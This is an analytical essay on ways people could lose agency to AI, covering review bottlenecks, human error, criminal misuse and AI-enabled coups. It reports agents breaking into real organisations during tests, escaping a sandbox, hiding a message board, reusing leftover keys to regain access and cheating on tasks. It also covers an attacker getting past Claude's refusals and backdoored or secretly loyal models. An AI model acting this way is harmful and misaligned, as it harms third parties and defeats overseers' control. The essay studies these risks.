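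The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit how much total time is saved. Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a feature and a colleague takes two hours to review it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 2.8, and review goes from 20% of the time to 71%. Even faster writing can never bring the total below two hours. Competitive pressure to drop review can therefore grow as AI improves, even though review takes no longer than before. A company could also respond by hiring more reviewers or having AI do the checking. The bottleneck alone doesn't show that reviewers have become careless, and it suggests, if anything, that Anthropic was still waiting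 for them to finish their reviews.

### Jobs and adoption

Labour data provide little evidence so far that the economy depends less on people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, but overall employment figures do not show large-scale job losses. A third of organisations expect AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, and almost half expect little or no change. These are managers' forecasts, which may be wrong or meant to impress investors.

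AI is a plausible cause of the fall in jobs among young developers, because it does well at the simple programming that beginners used to do. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would hurt beginners most even without AI. Whatever the cause, fewer beginners today could mean fewer experienced reviewers in ten years. Human influence would then shrink long after the jobs were lost, when people at the companies had probably forgotten the connection.

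Adoption is uneven too. Anthropic's economic research finds that people use Claude mainly for a limited set of tasks, most of them related to coding. Studies reviewed in the *AI Index* found that AI raised productivity by 26% in software development and by 14% to 15% in customer support. These figures don't show who makes the decisions. A company could keep all its staff while they approve whatever the AI suggests, or dismiss half of them while the rest direct the AI closely.

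### What would reveal a real loss of influence?

Companies could start by recording how often people overrule an AI system, but the number could be low either because reviewers are inattentive or because the AI is right. Planting errors would help distinguish these cases. If a hospital slipped 100 comparable mistakes a year into its AI's reports, and doctors caught 90 in the first year but only 60 in the fifth, their oversight would have weakened even if the AI had become more accurate.

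*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) uses a similar approach with programmers who work with AI agents. Some failures are silent, to test whether the programmers check without being told to. Others are visible, to test how they react once they know that the AI needs their judgement. The researchers also record where the programmers look, how they interact with the agent, their bodily responses and how engaged they feel. Behaviour alone can mislead, because someone who types little may have stopped paying attention or may have given a good instruction at the start.

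Another option is to measure how far advice steers people. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes a model in which ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05 per month, someone who starts out ignoring the advice would follow it 57% of the time after a year, and eventually 67% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but researchers could estimate ε by randomly varying the recommendations on harmless choices and measuring how often people's decisions changed with them. A high ε need not be bad if the advice is good. δ may matter more for agency, because it indicates whether people would go back to making their own decisions if the advice stopped. The Norwegian trial tested much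 the same thing for skills by taking the AI away.

Institutions need a different test. A city that uses AI to run its water supply could operate without it for one week each year and record the cost. If the cost kept rising, the city would be losing its ability to change course, even if nothing had gone wrong. Researchers could also track whether government policy still follows what voters want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this for 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002, and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the wealthy and interest groups. Critics replied that average and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. Without an agreed baseline for voters' influence, it would be difficult to prove that AI had reduced it.

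Outsiders mostly lack the data to run such tests on AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor some of its figures. Those evaluators could learn more about lost influence by asking how often Anthropic's researchers reject Claude's work and how much they could still do without it than by recalculating the 26%.

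## How could human error bring it about?

Skills can fade, and companies can delegate more work each year, without anyone making a mistake. An error could cause a more sudden loss of agency by giving an AI system a goal or a power that nobody meant it to have. A hospital that lets an AI system order its medicines could make four kinds of error:

1. It could give the system the wrong goal. The managers tell it to keep the cost of stock down, so it stops buying an antidote that doctors rarely need.
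2. It could give the system too much access. The system only has to place orders, but a technician also lets it change prescriptions.
3. It could remove human checks too early. The pharmacists stop reviewing orders after three good months, just before the first flu epidemic.
4. It could fail to secure the system. Someone leaves the password in a public file, and outsiders start placing orders too.

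Nobody at the hospital means any harm, but the first error would still leave it with a misaligned AI.

### A flipped sign

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model to write what people would like least. The model was GPT-2, a feeble ancestor of today's chatbots, so the case is history and says little about current systems. The researchers wanted it to continue passages of text in a positive tone. They asked people to choose the best of several continuations, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used the predictions as a reward. A penalty kept GPT-2 close to ordinary English. Roughly speaking, the model should have maximised

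score = r − βD

where r is the predicted rating, D measures how far the writing has moved from natural language, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That flip alone would also have rewarded unnatural language, and the model would have produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for unnatural language, so the two flips cancelled out and the penalty still worked. The model therefore maximised −r − βD, where r is the rating and βD is the penalty, so it learned to write fluent English that would get the worst possible rating. Raters were told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

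The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Since nobody was using the model, they could throw it away. They suggested adopting something like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the assembly line. The raters were reading the output during training and could have used such a cord to stop it.

The same project also produced a subtler error, although the code worked. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, again from human ratings. The accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reports that one version copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time. The researchers disagreed, and suspected that raters in a hurry had learned to look for copied sentences, which are rarely false. The model had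 learned what the raters rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers, had warned earlier that year in "What failure looks like" that a whole society could make this mistake.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Some accidents have no single mistake behind them. Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways the operators did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly or automatically that nobody has time to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in room bookings can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.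 Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where several small faults combined and confused the operators for hours.

The number of possible interactions in a system grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs that might interact badly and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers can test every component and many of the pairs, but never all the combinations. Safety devices help, but each one is another component. Perrow also thought that such systems are hard to manage, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a fixed drill immediately, and it is hard to train the same staff for both.

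Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to Perrow's theory on the grounds that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with very few disasters. On American aircraft carriers, even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations if they see a problem. Such examples are a good reason to keep trying to prevent accidents, but a carrier's crew practises the same landing thousands of times, whereas an AI developer may be testing a model unlike any it has handled before. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so a century without one would not clearly refute it.

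### The 2010 flash crash

The sudden fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010 shows the effects of tight coupling. Share indices were already down more than 4% that day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by the staff of two American market regulators, traced the fall to a badly chosen computer program used when traders were already nervous.

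An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The last time it sold that many, people did some of the trading by hand, the programs took account of price and time, and the sale took more than five hours. This time the firm used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it would sell more as trading increased. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, it would sell 4,500 in the next.

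High volume normally means there are plenty of buyers, but high-speed trading firms began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The volume shot up, so the program sold faster and finished in about 20 minutes.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers came back, and by 3 p.m. most shares had returned to sensible prices. A few had sold for a penny or for $100,000, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades. No human could have judged the situation in those few seconds. People had made the important decision long before, when they chose what would trigger a halt.

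The cause is still in dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader who worked from his parents' house in London with manipulating the market that day, and the Chicago exchange denied that high-speed trading was to blame. None of the programs resembled modern AI, but the crash shows that software can do exactly what people told it to and still cause a disaster before anyone understands why.

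### An open connection at Anthropic

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the computer systems of three real organisations during tests of how well Claude could attack simulated companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the causes. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, and neither company had checked properly.

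Irregular had also given one imaginary company a name that matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company instead and reached a database with several hundred rows. Each time, it recognised at some point that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public website after convincing itself that the website was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The software ran on 15 outside systems before the website's security removed it about an hour later. An experimental model broke into a third organisation, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

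The earliest breaches dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found all three cases within about a day. They would have been easy to miss, because only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed involved a breach. A person who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

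Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This explanation is convincing for the model that stopped, fairly convincing for the one that misjudged where it was, and less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the set-up, which is easier to fix than a model's behaviour. Still, a simple check of the internet connection would have prevented all three breaches.

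### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident was more serious, and its staff had several chances to prevent it. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The table lists the human decisions described in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
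| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents in a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| **5–7 July** | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service and overloaded it | Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests |
| **16–17 July** | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
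| **19–20 July** | An alarm led staff to agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and realised that OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

By then, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. They had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

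All four kinds of error played a part. The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems. Their training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating. In one case, an agent broke into the original version of a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it, and received a high reward. Many of the agents in the test already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had read that the graders would also check their method, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

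The agents also had too much access, because they shared an internal service that could reach the internet. The service had flaws that OpenAI did not know about. OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do at full strength. It later estimated, from its own test, that the instructions and software around its public chatbot can make such attacks over 100 times less likely.

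The agents used OpenAI's shared service both to exchange messages and to get onto the internet, so relying on that one service weakened several safeguards at once. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if one attempt in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, they fail together about 1,000 times as often.

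Perrow's theory explains the strange combination of faults better than it explains the delay. People had no time to react in the flash crash, but people at OpenAI had about three weeks between the June alarm and the shutdown. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has not explained in detail why staff let the June test continue, and outside researchers have not settled the question. OpenAI asked the two research organisations reviewing the incident to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

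In early August, Meta disclosed a similar case in which a model found ways around another company's security, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*.

### From an error to a permanent loss

Between 8 and 19 July, some of OpenAI's agents were operating outside anyone's control. OpenAI regained control within days and the consequences were bearable, so the incident was not a loss of control in the strict sense. For an error to take away people's agency permanently, it would also have to spread, people would have to discover it late, when they already depended on the system, and their attempts to recover would have to fail.

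GPT-2's flipped sign affected only one model, which was still in training. The errors at Anthropic and OpenAI spread further, and people discovered them late, but nobody depended on the models in those tests, so switching them off meant losing little more than research time. The stock market, which people did depend on, recovered in 2010 because the exchange could halt trading, buyers returned, and exchanges can cancel trades.

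Recovery can be slow even when people find the error quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start, so technicians had to repair them one by one. If AI had replaced the technicians and was running on the same computers, there might have been no one able to repair them.

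OpenAI's clean-up was also harder than turning off a machine, even though the company had expert help and was searching its own computers for models it had built. Repairing the shared service in early July deleted the agents' message board, but other agents built a new one within days. OpenAI had trained their model while the first board was in use, so the model had probably learned the habit. On 19 July a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything involving the model family behind the attack, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

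Suppose a developer discovers in 2032 that a training error four years earlier taught its model to hide its own mistakes. The model has since helped to train three successors, which may have the same fault. Hospitals and banks now rely on those successors. The developer still has a clean copy from 2028, but it is too weak to do the work, and most of the people who used to do it have left. Society could still recover by going back to the old model and retraining staff, but the next several years would be very bad.

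If each of the four steps followed independently in one case out of ten, only one serious error in 10,000 would end in permanent loss. But the steps are connected, because late discovery gives people more time to become dependent on a system, and people who depend on it have less reason to look for faults.

### Do accidents teach caution?

Flying became much safer partly because investigators study each crash and publish what they find. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of an incident led Anthropic to search its own records. Both companies tightened their safeguards and paused some of their work. OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot". On this view, small accidents are useful because they frighten companies and governments into acting before a large one happens.

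But a small accident can also make people overconfident. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttles' booster rockets after several flights. The shuttles had returned safely each time, so managers gradually came to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". OpenAI's staff may have reasoned similarly on 27 June, when agents were misbehaving but did not seem to have hurt anyone.

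The lessons people learn from an accident may also help prevent only similar ones. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic trading halts for individual shares, but in August 2015 the prices of many investment funds still diverged from the value of the shares they held. Near misses, including several false alarms of nuclear attack, are a biased sample, because nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

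The optimists are probably right that people learn from accidents they notice and can reverse. It is harder to say whether they would learn in time if they were also becoming more dependent on AI. Suppose AI causes 16 serious accidents this year, each with a 0.1% chance of being irreversible. Every year after that, better safeguards halve the number of accidents, but growing dependence doubles the chance that each one is irreversible. After four years there is only one accident a year, but it has a 1.6% chance of being irreversible, so the yearly risk of a permanent loss is about the same as at the start.

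## How could criminals or terrorists bring it about?

The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests, and their developers stopped them when they found out. A criminal who wanted such a break-in would have no reason to stop it or tell anyone. Criminals or terrorists could cause people to lose their agency in three ways. They could release an AI agent built to spread or do damage. They could carry out an attack, for example with a new disease, that killed so many people that governments and power companies stopped working. Profitable crime could also grow until people no longer trusted their banks, their records or each other, and handed more decisions to AI systems for protection.

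### Money, ideology and the wish to end humanity

Most criminals want money, so they need victims who can pay. A gang that extorts hospitals would do badly if the banking system collapsed. Such criminals are therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe on purpose, but there are many of them, and they could damage something important by accident.

People with a political cause usually want to change institutions, not destroy them, but a few groups have wanted mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese doomsday cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. Those attempts are not known to have killed anyone, but the cult then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had the motive and money for a biological attack but not the skill, and AI might give a similar group some of that skill.

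Someone might also want AI to replace people. Sutton welcomes that prospect but wants it to happen through cooperation. The closest violent example is the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in California by a man who believed that life should not exist. The bomb killed him and injured four others. Investigators said he had used an AI chatbot to look up explosives. A person with such beliefs doesn't need to make money or survive, so the threat of prison may not deter them. They might also be glad to release an agent that nobody could recall, whereas a thief would want to keep control of it.

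### Releasing a harmful agent

ChaosGPT, the 2023 program instructed to destroy humanity, had almost no ability to pursue that goal. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes it as a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model write its own next instructions. According to the article, it ran on GPT-3.5, a model even weaker than the GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues mention.

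Programs much simpler than AI have spread out of control. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He apparently meant no damage, but the program copied itself too often and disabled perhaps a tenth of the machines on the early internet. Conficker, a similar program from 2008, infected millions of computers. Security companies cut it off from its makers, but hundreds of thousands of machines still carried it years later.

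Ordinary computer worms use only the methods programmed into them, so a software patch that blocks those methods stops them from spreading. An AI agent could look for new methods. But a capable AI model needs far more computing power than a home computer has, so an agent would have to rent or steal access to powerful servers to spread.

Criminals already steal access to AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes attackers who stole the digital keys companies use to access AI models and ran their own attacks at the victims' expense. One activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic could cut these attackers off because the models were on its servers. It could not cut off an agent running an open-weight model, although the company renting out the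 servers could if it noticed.

In these cases, people still chose the targets and decided how to make money. A released agent would have to do both itself, keep finding computing power, and copy itself faster than defenders removed it. Nobody has publicly shown an agent doing all of this outside a test. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, The Korea Times reported.

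### What criminals have done with AI so far

Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found records of the attack online. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Claude at first flagged instructions to delete logs as suspicious. The attacker got past its refusals, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks. Live Science reports that the attacker stole data from nine agencies, including 195 million tax records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died.

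Some of those involved dispute parts of this account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit says ChatGPT gave the attacker advice, while OpenAI says its tools refused. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to make them sound dramatic. But Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved.

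The attacker also broke into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from the attack. Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the systems that run the water supply. It rated the server a valuable target and tried to guess the password, but failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further, and no new method of attacking industrial equipment. Dragos is worried because Claude found this equipment even though the attacker had shown no earlier interest in it. A thief looking for personal data could therefore end up interfering with a city's water supply without having planned to.

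The cases Anthropic describes show how much faster such crimes have become. It attributes several to people it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them went from a single stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an energy company, the attackers claimed they could control the electric car chargers in customers' homes. If they could control enough of them at once, they might be able to unbalance a local power grid.

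Some of the other crimes affected people's agency more directly. One French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14. The activist then built a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. People who fear such exposure may stop donating to parties or joining them. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI characters. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. In a few conversations, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

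Anthropic selected these cases because they were unusual, and it can't know how much of the harm would have happened without AI. It says that the methods were familiar and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. A separate Anthropic study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse found that the most dangerous attackers now stand out by how well they coordinate AI systems, and no longer by their technical skill. More people could therefore become dangerous without years of training.

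### Could AI help a novice make a virus?

A contagious disease is one of the few weapons that might let a small group kill enough people to break a country's institutions. AI seems to help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. But someone who can answer a question about a laboratory method may still be unable to carry it out.

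The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Half the participants could use the internet and mid-2025 AI models with the safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

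| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed the three core tasks** | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| **Grew cells successfully** | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Chance could easily explain the difference on the core tasks. It could also explain the difference in growing cells, though less easily. The group with AI got further through most of the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any AI model.

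The trial is reassuring about the average novice in the summer of 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about today's models, and nobody appears to have repeated it with them. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can't offer the same assurance about its current models.

The trial left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory without attracting attention. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites a 2025 RAND report, which concluded that a working weapon would still require specialist expertise. But an attacker could spend years on the work or already be a specialist. All five biology cases in Anthropic's report involved working scientists, some of whom hid where they were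 or what they were studying. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One of them had Claude write an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, which suggests that AI may speed up experts' work more than it helps beginners.

### Why the number of capable people matters

Even if each dangerous person is very unlikely to succeed, a large number of them could make a disaster probable. If each has a chance p of causing one in a given year, and their attempts are independent, then for n people

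chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses a chance of 0.1% per person per year, which is an illustration and not an estimate.

| People able and willing to try | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1% | 10% |
| **100** | 10% | 63% |
| **1,000** | 63% | Over 99.9% |

AI could increase the number of people who are both willing and able to kill on a huge scale, even if nobody became more violent. Suppose one person in a million would do it if they could. If only 50,000 people have the necessary skills, probably none of them is willing. If AI gave those skills to a billion people, about 1,000 of them would be willing.

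The calculation probably overstates the risk by treating everyone as equally dangerous. If ten experts each have a 0.1% chance and 990 amateurs each have a 0.001% chance, the yearly risk is about 2%, not 63%. The attempts may not be independent either. If all 1,000 people rely on the same AI model, one good safeguard could stop them all. But attackers can learn from each other's failures and copy a success.

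In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that governments can guard, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home. Some people would have used it, and no police force could have stopped them all.

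He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing crime and at cooperating. He does not claim to have proved this. One objection is that people also draw protective inventions from the urn, such as vaccines, and these might come first. The remedies he considers are also dangerous. Preventing every such crime might require constantly watching everybody, and a government with that power could take away the agency it was supposed to protect.

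AI becomes widely available faster than most dangerous technologies. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so defenders have little time to prepare for a new dangerous ability before anyone can download a model that has it. A software company could fix many weaknesses in that time, but a water utility might need ten years to replace its old equipment.

The gap may also be hard to widen. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting over 151 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose between May and July 2026. Anthropic says dangerous abilities can pass to the new model this way, while Claude's safeguards do not. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so independent confirmation would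 be valuable.

Closed models don't keep criminals out either, since the Mexican attacker used two of them. In one of the biology cases, a service that gave scientists unauthorised access to Claude was running again within days of a ban. It also began using more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. A developer's refusal therefore achieves little if an equally capable rival model will answer.

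### From a crime to a permanent loss

Societies have recovered from terrible harm, and even from the collapse of important government services. In 2022 a criminal gang called Conti disabled the Costa Rican finance ministry's tax and customs systems and demanded millions of dollars. The government declared a national emergency and refused to pay. Customs officers went back to paper, other countries sent help, and the systems gradually returned. The loss could have been permanent only if Costa Rica had had no paper procedures, customs officers or foreign help to fall back on.

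A great many deaths might not be enough to make humanity lose its agency. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but courts, kingdoms and the Church survived. English labourers gained influence, because landowners were short of workers and had to pay more despite a law against it. If a pandemic struck an economy with very capable AI, employers could replace the dead with machines, so the survivors might gain no bargaining power. If the machines also took over the work of dead engineers and officials, people might have trouble taking it back.

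Crime for profit would probably do its damage more slowly. It has often stayed within limits, partly because thieves depend on a working economy. Card fraud, for example, costs well under 0.1% of what people spend with cards. But no single gang has to consider the total damage, and criminals can overwhelm a weak state. In Haiti, armed gangs have taken over most of the capital without using AI, and people there have lost much of their say over their own lives. Haitians can still hope for help from abroad or a stronger government. For humanity to lose its agency permanently, crime would have to weaken institutions almost everywhere, and something other than ordinary people would have to end up in charge.

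### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The same AI can find software flaws for both defenders and criminals. In August 2026 OpenAI gave approved security professionals access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says the model found previously unknown flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, which Google then fixed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its makers use AI to repair 95 of them before release. Most of the flaws that criminals could find with an equally good AI would already be gone. But if the makers find the same 95 flaws after release, and customers take a month to install the repairs, criminals have a month to exploit the flaws. How quickly people make repairs may therefore matter more than who has the better AI.

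Google can update Chrome on most devices within days, whereas a small town's water utility may have no security staff. Still, Dragos found that attackers who use AI mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords, so basic precautions would stop many of them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied two groups that used AI against organisations in Latin America. One group tried nine versions of the same tool in about two hours, which shows that AI can make a mediocre attacker persistent. But the groups left their own servers so exposed that researchers could read their scripts. Such mistakes may become less common, because criminals could ask an AI to check their security too.

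Defenders are in a weaker position against disease. Scientists designed one of the COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. AI could therefore shorten the design work to minutes and still save almost no time overall. Better ventilation and protective masks would work against many diseases, including unknown ones, but somebody has to install or buy them before an outbreak.

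Successful defence can also reduce people's agency. If criminals need only three hours to take over a bank's systems, the bank can't wait for a manager to wake up and approve a response. It will probably let an AI system freeze accounts and disconnect branches without approval, and if attacks get faster, it will drop more human checks. Governments could relieve similar pressure on two rival insurers by requiring both to keep their human reviewers, but criminals wouldn't obey a rule to slow their attacks.

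## How could a government or a small group use AI to take lasting power?

Unlike criminals, governments already run a country's police, army and tax office, but they have never been certain that people would follow orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay paperwork, and engineers can stay at home. AI could give a ruler workers and weapons that always obey, which might let a small group take power and keep it.

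### The power to refuse

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials claimed that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and declared a state of emergency. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally commanded nearly every armed person in the country. They sent about 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks into Moscow and banned most of the city's newspapers.

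Then people stopped following the plotters' orders. An elite KGB unit surrounded the country house of Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, but let him leave for the parliament building. Its commander later said he had disobeyed an order to arrest Yeltsin, though not everyone believes him. An officer of the tank battalion outside parliament changed sides. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank to address the crowd, and state television showed it on the evening news. The plotters planned to storm the building, but the units they had chosen would not do it, and the coup collapsed on 21 August.

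Most officials did not refuse to go along with the coup, and nearly 70% of local Communist Party committees either backed it or tried to stay neutral. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side without fighting each other, so each one watches what the others do. A few visible refusals can therefore change everyone's expectations, but they don't always. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the government jailed him and sent other units.

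Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one AI model ran all 20 units and was also 90% likely to obey, the chance would be 90%, because there would be one decision instead of 20. Real commanders influence each other, so 12% is probably too low. A developer could prevent such a coup by making the model refuse, because then none of the 20 units would take part.

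### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power.

A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally. A human tax inspector answers to a boss but also cares about the law, colleagues and their own reputation, while an AI inspector might only follow the boss's instructions. The leader could make this change openly, arguing that voters elected the president, not the civil service.

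AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A model might work reliably for an army or a ministry for years while secretly favouring the person who arranged its training. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on to later models. Experiments suggest that something like this is technically possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But inspectors with enough access can find hidden aims. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams discovered an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

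Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. They could use it to plan a takeover, break into computer systems or design weapons. Without it, they would normally need thousands of experts, some of whom would reveal the plot.

### Presidents, generals and executives

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes to power: a military coup, a private group building its own armed force, and an elected leader dismantling the checks on their power.

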